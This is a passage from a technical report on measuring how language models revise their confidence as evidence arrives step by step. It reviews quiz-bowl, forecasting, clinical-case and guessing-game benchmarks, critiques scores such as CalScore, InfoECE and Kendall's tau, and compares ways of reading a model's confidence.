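But every quiz bowl clue, including the first, is supposed to identify the answer uniquely. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that players scorn questions that begin misleadingly. Under the rule used for the freezer, the answer is therefore determined at step 1. Later clues make a given player more likely to recognise it. A model can justifiably be certain at once if it knows the librettist, but should otherwise hold back. This makes quiz bowl a good test of whether a model can judge its own knowledge, but a weaker test of how it weighs inconclusive evidence.

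When to buzz also depends on the scoring and the opponents. In the QANTA 2026 competition, a wrong answer lost half as many points as a right one earned. An answer that is right with probability *P* therefore gains *P* − 0.5(1 − *P*) on average, which is positive whenever *P* exceeds one third. Waiting may still be better, unless an opponent is about to answer. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1-mini buzz only when its stated confidence was at least 0.90. It buzzed on 94.2% of questions and was right on 72.5% of those, so it was overconfident, although the entry had the best score in the competition.

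### GRACE

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used quiz bowl to compare models' calibration with people's. Six experienced writers and ten editors produced 243 questions with 1,236 sentences of clues. As they wrote, they could see GPT-3.5's answer and confidence after each sentence. They were told to keep the model from answering correctly until at least the second-to-last sentence, while making sure that most people could answer by the end. For example, in a question whose answer was "three", an editor replaced a clue about the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic because the model got it right.

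Seventeen human teams then played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral 7B Instruct. A right answer earned ten points, and an early wrong one lost five. Sung and colleagues calculated the models' buzzes in advance. They gave each model the first clue, then the first two, and so on, and recorded its guess each time. The model buzzed once the probability it gave to the words of its guess passed a threshold, about 0.97 for the GPT models and 0.95 for Mistral. The matches yielded 1,749 records of human and model buzzes. In a separate survey, fifteen players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would have buzzed, which shows what people thought before they were ready to answer.

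The calibration score, CalScore, combines three numbers at each clue *t*. The first, *g*, is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second, *c*, is its confidence, and the third, *h*, represents how far human teams have already succeeded. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

where r rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess at 0.9 confidence contributes −0.81 when *h* is 0.1, but only −0.18 when *h* is 0.8. The idea is that a confident error does more harm when people don't yet know enough to catch it.

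| Model | Brier score | Error without human weighting | CalScore | CalScore from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.373 | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.679 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.490 | 0.739 | 0.803 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.846 |

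The first three columns of figures use the models' stated confidence, and the last uses the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A program that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, better than every model here.

CalScore is meant to measure calibration, but it rewards a model for overstating its confidence when a guess is probably right and understating it when the guess is probably wrong. Without the human weighting, a guess with probability *p* of being right and reported confidence *c* contributes (2*p* − 1) × *c* on average. If *p* is 0.6, reporting 0.6 contributes 0.12, while claiming certainty contributes 0.20. If *p* is 0.4, the model does best to report zero. The Brier score does not have this problem, since honest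 confidence gives the best expected result.

The definition of *h* is also unclear. Sung and colleagues describe 1 − *h* as the proportion of people who have not yet answered correctly, but they calculate *h* as correct human buzzes divided by all human buzzes so far. If only one team in ten has buzzed, and it answered correctly, *h* is 0.1 by the description but 1 by the calculation. In any case, the human weighting barely changes the results for the two GPT models.

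The buzzes are easier to interpret. GPT-4 guessed correctly on 31% of questions with 60% of the clues revealed and on 52% with all of them revealed. GPT-4o guessed correctly on 32% and 54%. For most of a question, these models were more accurate than the lower three quarters of the human players, but those players had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. When people had a correct guess, they usually buzzed more than half the time, while the models buzzed less than 45% of the time. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on a correct guess and the models became less likely to.

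The models' wrong guesses were sometimes far off, such as "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe" for a question about Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Models did best with clues containing distinctive proper names and worst with descriptions. The human advantage was not uniform, however, as GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject.

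Some of the models' overconfidence comes from the way the questions were made. The instructions encouraged writers to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses from GPT-3.5, and selecting misleading material makes calibration look worse, as it does with hand-picked sequences of laboratory results. Sung and colleagues also set the buzzing thresholds using ordinary quiz bowl questions, where a probability of 0.97 may have been a more reliable sign of a right answer. GRACE is good evidence that these models of 2023 and 2024 were poor at deciding when to answer hard questions aimed at their weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about their calibration on typical questions.

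### Forecasts that move with the news

Buzzes show when people became willing to answer, but not how much each clue changed their minds. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) measures such changes using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and can revise their estimates. Its test, EvolveCast, compares a model's change in probability after a news item with the change in the site's combined forecast.

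To match news to forecasts, Yuan and colleagues kept yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts and treated each new comment of 20 characters or more as a sign that something had happened. They searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the article whose text was most similar to the comment's. This produced 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The model first gave a forecast as of the date the question opened, then another as of the article's date, with the article's title and headline in the prompt.

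They did not score forecasts against what eventually happened, which is a poor reference for a single early forecast. Suppose the evidence in March justifies a probability of 0.20 and the event happens in June. A March forecast of 0.90 would then score far better than the justified one. Outcomes can still test calibration across a large set of questions, but they can't show whether a headline should have moved a forecast by five points or by fifteen.

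Yuan and colleagues tested three small DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they were built on. They labelled each change in the forecast as up, down or still. When the labels were based on the models' stated confidence, they matched the crowd's between 22% and 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When asked directly whether the news should raise, lower or leave the forecast, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matched the crowd 47% of the time and the 8-billion one 49%. Supplying every news item since the question opened reduced the match rate for both, and giving the models the crowd's forecast did not help.

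Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts were "heavily underresponsive". The degree is hard to judge because, as Jhang points out, they did not directly compare how far models and people moved. Their main measure of size is the average squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 or 16 percentage points. This measure does not separate underreaction from overreaction. If the crowd moves ten points, a model that doesn't move has the same squared error as one that moves twenty. Some of the evidence does fit underreaction, since the two larger DeepSeek models strongly favoured "still" when asked for a direction. But when giving probabilities, the models often moved where the crowd had not.

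The scales may have contributed to both the apparent underreaction and the poor match in direction. Models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not revise it by less than about ten points, while any movement of the crowd counted as a change. Yuan and colleagues also converted the crowd's probability *P* to 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is the base-2 logarithm of 2*P*. This leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged but turns a probability of 1 into 0.73. A crowd that moved from 0.5 to 1 would therefore appear to have moved only 23 points, and a model that made the same move would appear to have overreacted.

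More important, the crowd and the model had different evidence. The crowd's shift reflected everything that happened between the opening of the question and the article, perhaps months of news, while in the main test the model saw one headline. A smaller shift could have been the right response to that headline. Giving the model all the collected news makes the evidence more similar. Doing so didn't help, which suggests that these models had trouble combining reports, but the headlines a search engine returned are not a full record of what forecasters read.

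### Whether a crowd is a sound standard

A crowd has two clear advantages over a single expert. Individual quirks partly cancel out, and its forecast is dated, so hindsight can't affect it. Yuan and colleagues also cite Metaculus's record over five years, in which about half of the observed frequencies fell within the 90% interval around perfect calibration. If the crowd were perfectly calibrated, about nine in ten would, so the record is weaker support than it seems, though the misses could still be small in absolute terms.

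Even a well-calibrated crowd can respond too slowly to news. Suppose 100 people forecast 0.40, and news arrives that justifies 0.70. If only 30 of them return to the site that day and revise to 0.70, a simple average moves to 0.49. A model that went straight to 0.70 would be correct, but the test would record a large overreaction. The people who do return may also revise too little, as people did with the poker chips.

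Crowd forecasts are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size, and more reliable once they have settled than in the hours after an announcement. A careful test would wait a fixed time before recording the crowd's new forecast and would leave out periods with several important events. It would also include questions where nothing relevant happened. The estimated probability that something will occur by December should often fall as December approaches, and a model that knows the date should lower its estimate too, even without news.

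### Medical cases in stages

Medicine already has many cases that unfold in order and come with answers written by specialists. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Arya Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and collected 16,254 responses, according to HealthDay (2026). The models first received a patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the physical examination findings and laboratory results. Along the way they had to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the facts so far) and later a final diagnosis.

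Every model failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, but the failure rate for final diagnoses was below 40%. The models included Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. An overall score that combined five kinds of clinical question ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4.

Part of that contrast may come from the form of the questions rather than from models handling early uncertainty badly. The questions asked models to select every option that applied, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* defines the failure rate as the share of questions "not answered fully correctly". If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 20% of the time, a failure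 rate of 0.80. A final diagnosis usually has one correct answer and far fewer chances for error. More direct evidence of a real fault is 2 Minute Medicine's report that the models consistently settled on a single answer too soon when they should have given a list.

*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, published by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that all the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That would mean a failure rate below 10%, so the two figures were probably counted differently, for example by giving credit for partly correct answers. The hospital group also explains that a model that failed at the differential diagnosis still received the next set of facts. This keeps the stages comparable, but it hides the effects of an early mistake, because a doctor who leaves the right disease off the list may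 never order the test that would reveal it.

The cases came from the MSD Manual, a public medical reference, and medical students graded the responses against its answer keys. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), warned that the models might have seen the cases in training. She also noted that the models had no access to outside tools and that student grading is somewhat subjective. Asking a model for the final diagnosis from only the first few facts would help show whether it was reasoning from the later results or recognising the case.

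Models can score much better under a different standard. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases. For 143 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, one measure was whether the model's list contained the correct diagnosis. A list with the right disease and four poor suggestions passes that test but fails one that requires every selection to match the key. The study also compared the model with doctors, whereas a failure rate against an answer key does not show how many doctors would have matched the key.

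Answer keys like these grade the answer at each stage rather than the revision between stages. The script concordance test, long used in medical education, grades the revision itself. It gives a short case and a possible diagnosis, adds a fact, and asks how far the fact supports or undermines the diagnosis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. People score higher the more closely their judgements match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). McCoy and colleagues made a version for language models with 750 questions from ten collections, described in PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*

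Expert panels provide a reference where nobody can calculate one, and their disagreements show which facts are ambiguous. But a rating of *+2* doesn't correspond to a fixed number of decibans. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that the five-point scale can lead to misunderstandings and false assessments by the panel, and cites a recommendation to use three points. One expert may be rating the strength of the new fact and another the change in probability. If the diagnosis was already close to certain, a strongly positive test could get +2 from the first expert and 0 from the second, although both had read it correctly.

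## Presenting the evidence and reading the model's confidence

Once the tester has a reference belief for each step, they need to measure the model's own belief at that step. The result depends on how they present the evidence and how they convert the model's output into a probability.

### A fresh prompt or a running conversation

With fresh prompts, the tester starts a new session at every step and gives the model the question and all the evidence so far. The third prompt contains the first three chips but none of the model's earlier replies. In a running conversation, each message adds one piece of evidence, and the model's earlier replies stay in the text.

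A model that gets a fresh prompt at each step has no earlier answer to stick to. If its belief is wrong at step 8, it either misjudged the eight pieces of evidence or was biased from the start. Fresh prompts can reveal miscounting, wrongly weighted evidence, and too much influence from the first lines of a text. Testing for attachment to an earlier answer, or for failure to keep using facts over many turns, requires a running conversation, but a poor result in that format could have any of these causes.

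A third format helps to separate the effect of gradual delivery from the effect of answering along the way. The evidence arrives in turns, but the tester asks for only one answer per conversation and starts a new conversation for each step being tested. Suppose that after all twelve chips, a model assigns the mostly red bag a probability of 0.96 from a fresh prompt, 0.93 in a conversation with one question at the end, and 0.85 in a conversation with a question after every chip. Gradual delivery then lowered the probability by 0.03, and answering along the way lowered it by another 0.08.

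Experiments on auditors give a reason to check whether the timing of the question changes the effect of evidence order. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel presented mixed evidence in different orders. In one experiment, the order mattered when auditors gave a judgement after every item but not when they judged once at the end. In another, it mattered either way. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that timing also matters for language models, but that many models' order effects diverged from the human pattern. The effects were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

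Asking again can change a model's confidence even with no new evidence. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B 200 trivia questions, then told it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. No wrong answers became right and only five right answers became wrong, yet the model's stated confidence fell by an average of ten percentage points. In a test that asks after every clue, some of the change in confidence between steps could therefore come from the repetition. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier answers can vary with the model, the release and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), so a check on one version may not hold for the next.

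A justified change can look like this kind of drift. *AMEL* (2026) had three small models (GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B) judge 21 items in a single conversation. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth item. The paper attributes this to the accumulating history of answers. But the later items also called for more "no" answers, so a model that couldn't see its earlier replies would show much of the same rise. Alternating positive and negative items removed the trend, but this would happen under either explanation. Judging each item in a fresh prompt, in the same fixed order, would distinguish the two explanations.

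When a model answers several questions in one reply, the answers can also affect one another. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated likelihoods before or after priors and posteriors. Jhang found that a Qwen3 model's reported updates differed by an average of 7.9 points depending on whether it was asked for one direct estimate or several. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, had GPT, Llama and Qwen models predict points on an unknown curve from a few observations. Predictions listed in one reply were more consistent with one another but matched the observations less well than separate answers did, because each number depended on the ones before it. A tester who wants probabilities for four suspects should decide before the test whether to ask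 one question or four, and use the same format at every step.

### Five ways to read confidence

The simplest method is to ask for a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose suppliers hide the underlying probabilities, and the correct reply after one red chip is 70%. But the answers can be coarse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,056 stated probabilities per model as biological evidence accumulated, and each model that wrote its probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. A model that tends to give round numbers might report 95% both before and after a chip that should move its estimate from 93% to 97%.

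Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the replies agree. If 14 of 20 replies name the mostly red bag, the confidence is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. However, agreement measures how consistently a model chooses an answer, which may not match how probable that answer is. After one red chip, a perfect reasoner who has to name the likelier bag will choose the mostly red one all twenty times. The measured confidence will then be 1.00, although the justified belief is 0.70.

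If the tester can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word, one reply to a multiple-choice question is enough to measure its confidence. The tester divides the probability of each option's letter by the total for all the letters. The tester should also check that total, because a model that gives most of its probability to words such as "The" has hardly answered the question. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) interpreted these readings only when the permitted answers had a total probability of at least 0.3. Letter probabilities also share some of the ambiguity of repeated samples, because a model trained to pick the best option may put nearly all its probability on one letter even when the evidence justifies a belief of only 0.70.

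The remaining two methods start from an answer the model has already given. For P(True), the tester shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". For P(Sufficient), the tester asks whether the evidence so far is enough to conclude that this answer, and no other, is correct.

P(True) and P(Sufficient) are different quantities, as the freezer case in the previous section shows. At step 4, Chloe and Dev are the only suspects left. If nothing favours either, P(True) for Chloe should be 0.5 and P(Sufficient) should be 0. At step 5, when Dev's alibi arrives, both values should be 1. In the chips example, P(Sufficient) should stay at 0 because no number of draws strictly rules out the other bag. P(Sufficient) therefore suits puzzles in which clues eliminate answers, but it can't replace a probability when the evidence is inconclusive.

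### Rotating the answer options

Letter probabilities can depend on where an option stands in the list. Suppose a model's belief in the mostly red bag is 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3, but the model doubles the odds of whichever option comes first. With the mostly red bag listed first, the odds become 14 to 3 and the reading is 0.82. With that bag listed second, they become 7 to 6 and the reading is 0.54. The average of the two readings is 0.68, slightly below the model's belief. Averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives exactly 0.70, because the doubling in one order cancels the halving in the other. A plain average of the probabilities is exact only if the bias raises the probability in one order by the same amount as it lowers it in the other.

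With four options, a rotation like BayesBench's puts each option in every position over four prompts, but mostly keeps the same options next to each other. Using all 24 possible orders also removes the influence of neighbouring options, but takes six times as many prompts. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process audio, describes both methods as consistently reducing position bias in multiple-choice tests. A sequential-evidence test must use the same set of orders at every step. Otherwise, a change of order could make the measured confidence drop from 0.82 to 0.54 with no new evidence.

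### Guessing games with hints

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same conversations. Two of its four datasets were guessing games generated with language models. One model, the hinter, was given a secret object or city and produced a helpful but not too obvious hint at each turn. Another, the guesser, made its best guess and reported whether other answers would still fit. A game ended when the guess was right and the guesser reported that no other answer would fit. The researchers discarded games that never reached that point, which left 1,848 turns about 226 objects and 1,625 turns about 223 cities.

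Requiring the guesser to rule out alternatives stops a lucky guess from ending the game, but a model still judges whether it has done so, and may be wrong. In one example, the hints after four turns are that the city is inland, tropical and in South-East Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but many other cities fit those hints.

The other two datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, were collections of quiz bowl questions. In both, later clues make the answer easier to recognise instead of eliminating candidates.

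At each turn of the finished conversations, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) gave one answer each, and every method measured the model's confidence in that answer. The models did not choose the questions, and the text did not include their earlier guesses, so this experiment cannot show whether they tend to stick to a previous answer.

The first of the two scores, InfoECE, compares confidence with accuracy at similar stages of the game. Turn *i* of a game with *L* turns has an information level of *i*/*L*, so the third of six turns counts as halfway. Zhang and colleagues divide these levels into groups, then calculate

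InfoECE = average over groups of |share of right answers − average confidence|

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time early in the games, 30% in the middle and 80% late, with average confidences of 40%, 50% and 80%. The gaps are 30, 20 and 0 points, so InfoECE, their average, is 16.7. Zero is the best score, but it does not guarantee sensible confidence. If half the answers at a stage are right, a model that gave 0% confidence to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would have an average confidence of 50% and a gap of zero.

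Kendall's tau, the second score, measures how consistently confidence rises. It is the number of pairs of turns in a game in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. The size of each change doesn't affect tau, so confidences of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 score a perfect 1. Ties add nothing to the numerator, so confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 score 0.5 even though they never fall.

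The table gives the results of the two larger models on the city game, with both scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Llama 70B, InfoECE | Llama 70B, tau | Qwen 72B, InfoECE | Qwen 72B, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 65.52 | 16.92 | 67.04 | 52.81 |
| Stated percentage after reasoning | 70.16 | 18.24 | 64.63 | 79.00 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.88 | 2.59 | 68.93 | 12.52 |
| P(True) | 79.97 | 3.29 | 57.56 | 54.87 |
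| P(Sufficient) | 5.27 | 81.51 | 28.32 | 83.76 |

Llama 70B named the right city on only 18.58% of turns. An InfoECE of 79.97 therefore means that P(True) stayed close to certainty for most of the game, however little evidence the model had. P(Sufficient) did far better, but low accuracy favours any method that reports low confidence. A program that always reported zero confidence would have an InfoECE of about 19 on Llama's answers and about 16 on Qwen's, better than everything in the table except the 5.27. The tau values are stronger evidence for P(Sufficient), since constant confidence would give a tau of zero.

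The advantage did not extend to every dataset. On the object game with Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 45.86, slightly worse than the 42.12 of P(True). On the two quiz bowl datasets, agreement among samples was the best calibrated method in four of the eight comparisons. The prompts for both P(True) and P(Sufficient) always listed the affirmative option as A, so a preference for that letter could have inflated either score.

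Tau was generally higher when Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the true answer at every turn instead of confidence in the model's latest guess. For P(Sufficient) with Qwen 72B on the city game, tau rose from 83.76 to 93.91. The latest guess may change from Jakarta at one turn to Bogor at the next, and the difference between those two confidences doesn't show how much the model revised its belief in either city. A test of revision should follow the same answer, or preferably the whole set of answers, from start to finish.

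### Turns that add nothing

The model's confidence might rise just because the conversation is getting longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with a placebo, a question whose answer reveals nothing, such as whether the city has roads. They compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo, and after the real hint.

In the city game, a placebo raised P(True) for Qwen 72B by 14.61 points, from 51.98 to 66.59, about half the 29.27-point gain from the real hint. For Llama 8B, the placebo raised it by 11.75 points and the real hint by only 9.69. Stated percentages usually moved less after a placebo, but they did not track real information well either. For example, Qwen 7B's stated percentage fell by 9.29 points after a real hint.

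Zhang and colleagues consider P(Sufficient) the most robust method here, partly because it often fell after a placebo. For Llama 70B, it fell from 14.27 to 2.97 after the placebo and rose to 27.58 after the real hint, so it did separate the two kinds of turn. But a fact that reveals nothing should leave a belief unchanged, so the fall is also an error, in the opposite direction from P(True)'s. For Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) did not separate the two kinds of turn, since it fell by 11.80 points after the placebo and by 12.98 after the real hint.

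Relevant but indecisive evidence can also raise a model's confidence that it has enough to answer. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models questions that required three linked paragraphs, and replaced any missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones so that the length of the text did not reveal the gaps. When the model had the first two links but not the last, its confidence reading before training was 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. The researchers then trained three Qwen models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and Kimi K2.6 to report confidence that matched their own success rates, estimated from ten sampled answers for each set of evidence. Training lowered the 0.71 to 0.16. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they asked whether the evidence was enough before the model had given any answer, which prevents a particular guess from influencing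 the reading.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the conversations with a short summary of the same hints. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average, whereas Laban and colleagues found that models did worse in multi-turn conversations on other tasks. Confidence changed much more. On the object game, P(Sufficient) fell from 63.13 with the conversation to 13.23 with the summary for Qwen 7B, and from 34.80 to 15.30 for Llama 70B. Testers who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference. However, a model wrote the summaries, so lost details could account for some of the drop.

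### When confidence should fall

Zhang and colleagues treat steadily rising confidence as a goal because the games are designed so that each hint brings the model closer to the answer. That goal is wrong when the evidence is mixed. In the table of chip draws at the start of this report, the justified beliefs at the five points are 0.70, 0.50, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.97. Of the ten pairs of points, eight rise, one falls and one is tied, so a perfect reasoner has a tau of 0.70. Model B scores higher, at 0.80, even though its line is almost flat.

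Even a clue that only eliminates wrong answers can justify lower confidence in the leading answer. Suppose three suspects have probabilities of guilt of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and a new alibi clears the first. The other two each rise to 0.50. The list of suspects is shorter and the true culprit's probability has risen, but confidence in the leading answer should drop from 0.90 to 0.50.

This affects how to interpret a result from Lei and Cooper. As they revealed more points on a curve, the models' confidence first dipped and then recovered, and it dipped earlier when the most informative points came first. They note that new observations can only shrink the set of curves that fit, and they attribute the dip to the models' own revision of their beliefs. That description is fair, but the dip need not be a fault. A point that rules out the favourite curve should make a reasoner less certain for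 a while, just as the alibi did. Judging whether the dip was justified requires comparing the models' confidence with a reference belief. Tau is a reasonable score only when every clue should raise belief in the answer being tracked.

### Calibration at a single turn

Unlike InfoECE, which groups answers by how much evidence the model has seen, the more common expected calibration error (ECE) groups them by confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates ECE separately at each turn. Its score, ECE@T, sorts the answers at turn *T* into bands of similar confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at turn 2 with 0.90 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 0.60 confidence, of which 24 are right.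 The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so ECE@2 is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. ECE@T would detect the miscalibration of the model that gave its right answers a confidence of 0 and its wrong ones 1, which InfoECE would miss.

In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered questions and then received a message trying to change their minds. The main measure of confidence was the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. For Llama on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the error rose from 6.43% at the first turn to 26.41% at the second. Pooling all turns gave 9.36%, which would have hidden most of the problem, because overconfidence at one turn can cancel underconfidence at another. The error did not always rise. For Gemma's stated confidence on Natural Questions, another question set, it was very high at both turns, at 48.11% and then 47.39%.

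### Confidence signals that disagree

Tran took four measurements of the same answers: stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer, P(True), and the output of a probe. The probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. He fitted it to the first-turn answers and left it unchanged afterwards. The table gives the average change in each signal for Qwen 2.5 7B after three kinds of second message.

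| Second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer again" | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| A challenge with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| A challenge with the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After the challenge with the right answer, accuracy rose to 84.5%. Stated confidence fell, confidence measured by likelihood rose, and P(True) did not change, so a tester's conclusion about whether the model had become more sure would depend on the measure used.

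After the challenge with a wrong answer, the two measures' calibration errors also moved in opposite directions, with stated confidence improving from 0.50 to 0.38 and likelihood worsening from 0.23 to 0.41. The improvement in stated confidence is misleading because the gap between its average and the share of correct answers widened slightly. Stated confidence averaged 0.28 when 59% of answers were right, then 0.10 when 44% were right.

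These comparisons were exploratory, and neither of the two hypotheses that Tran had registered in advance held up. The exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen 2.5 7B. In Phi-4, for example, stated confidence moved the other way. But the signals also disagreed in the four other models with full comparisons, all of which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Comparing a likelihood from one study with a stated percentage from another is therefore unsafe, as is switching methods partway through a test.

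### The same answer with different weight behind it

The same belief can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Under a uniform prior, one head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give the next flip a 0.50 chance of heads, so no reading of the model's confidence at that point can distinguish the two cases. One more head should raise the first figure to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or 0.51.

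Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether models respect it. They gave a model 64 coin flips, either as a full list or as a summary of the totals, then added the same 16 new flips to both. A perfect reasoner would treat the list and the summary alike. To measure how firmly a model held its estimate, they calculated how many new flips the old evidence was worth:

weight = number of new flips × (influence of the old evidence ÷ influence of the new)

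Here, influence means how much the final estimate changes when the proportion of heads in the old or new flips changes. For a perfect reasoner, the influences are 64/82 and 16/82 (the two extra flips in the denominator come from the uniform prior). Their ratio is 4, so the weight is 16 × 4, or 64. If the old and new flips had equal influence, the weight would be 16.

The researchers tested nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. The 64 flips were worth 20 to 53 flips when presented as a list and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The researchers then compared the formats more directly, using lists and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate. In four of six models, the new flips moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen 3.8 27B, they moved it 2.5 times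 as far after a list as after a summary. Only Qwen 3 32B treated the two formats alike, but when the question was worded differently, it gave the summary five times the weight of the list.

The wording of the question could even determine whether the answer reflected the evidence. After a list of 64 flips, the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave to heads on the next flip followed the proportion of heads in the list fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips, the slope was 0.02.

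Reasoning removed most of the discrepancy between the list and the summary. When Qwen 3 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B wrote out the counts before answering, they weighted 64 flips as if there were 58 to 67, in either form. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Running totals, which BayesBench used in its coin task, mean a model doesn't have to count, but they may also change how much the next flip shifts its belief. A tester can measure this by running the same sequence in both forms and comparing the model's revisions as well as its beliefs.

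## Measuring the step at which a model becomes confident

A tester who records the model's confidence after every piece of evidence can work out how much evidence the model needed to become confident. Three measures do this, and they can give different results for the same run. The step of first confidence is the first step at which the model's confidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The step of stable confidence is the first step from which confidence in the same answer stays at or above the threshold until the end. The turn of first answer, used in tests where the model may either answer or wait, is the turn on which the model first answers.

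Suppose a question has two possible answers with even prior odds, and five pieces of evidence arrive.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Reference belief | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.923 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.973 | 0.97 |

The reference belief reaches the threshold of 0.9 at step 4. The model reaches first confidence at step 2, two steps too soon, and stable confidence at step 4. A tester who recorded only the stable step would miss the early overconfidence, and one who recorded only the first step would miss that the model's confidence fell when contrary evidence arrived.

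The words "in the same answer" matter when there are several suspects. A model that is 95% sure of Ben at one step and 95% sure of Chloe at the next is above the threshold both times, but its stable confidence can begin no earlier than the second step, when it switches to Chloe.

The reference belief can itself fall back below the threshold. In the twelve-chip sequence at the start of this report, it reaches 0.95 on the tenth chip, drops to 0.93 when the eleventh is blue, and recovers on the twelfth. Its stable step is therefore the twelfth, but a blue thirteenth chip would have taken the belief below the threshold again. The stable step can be identified only after the sequence ends, and it depends on where the tester chose to end it.

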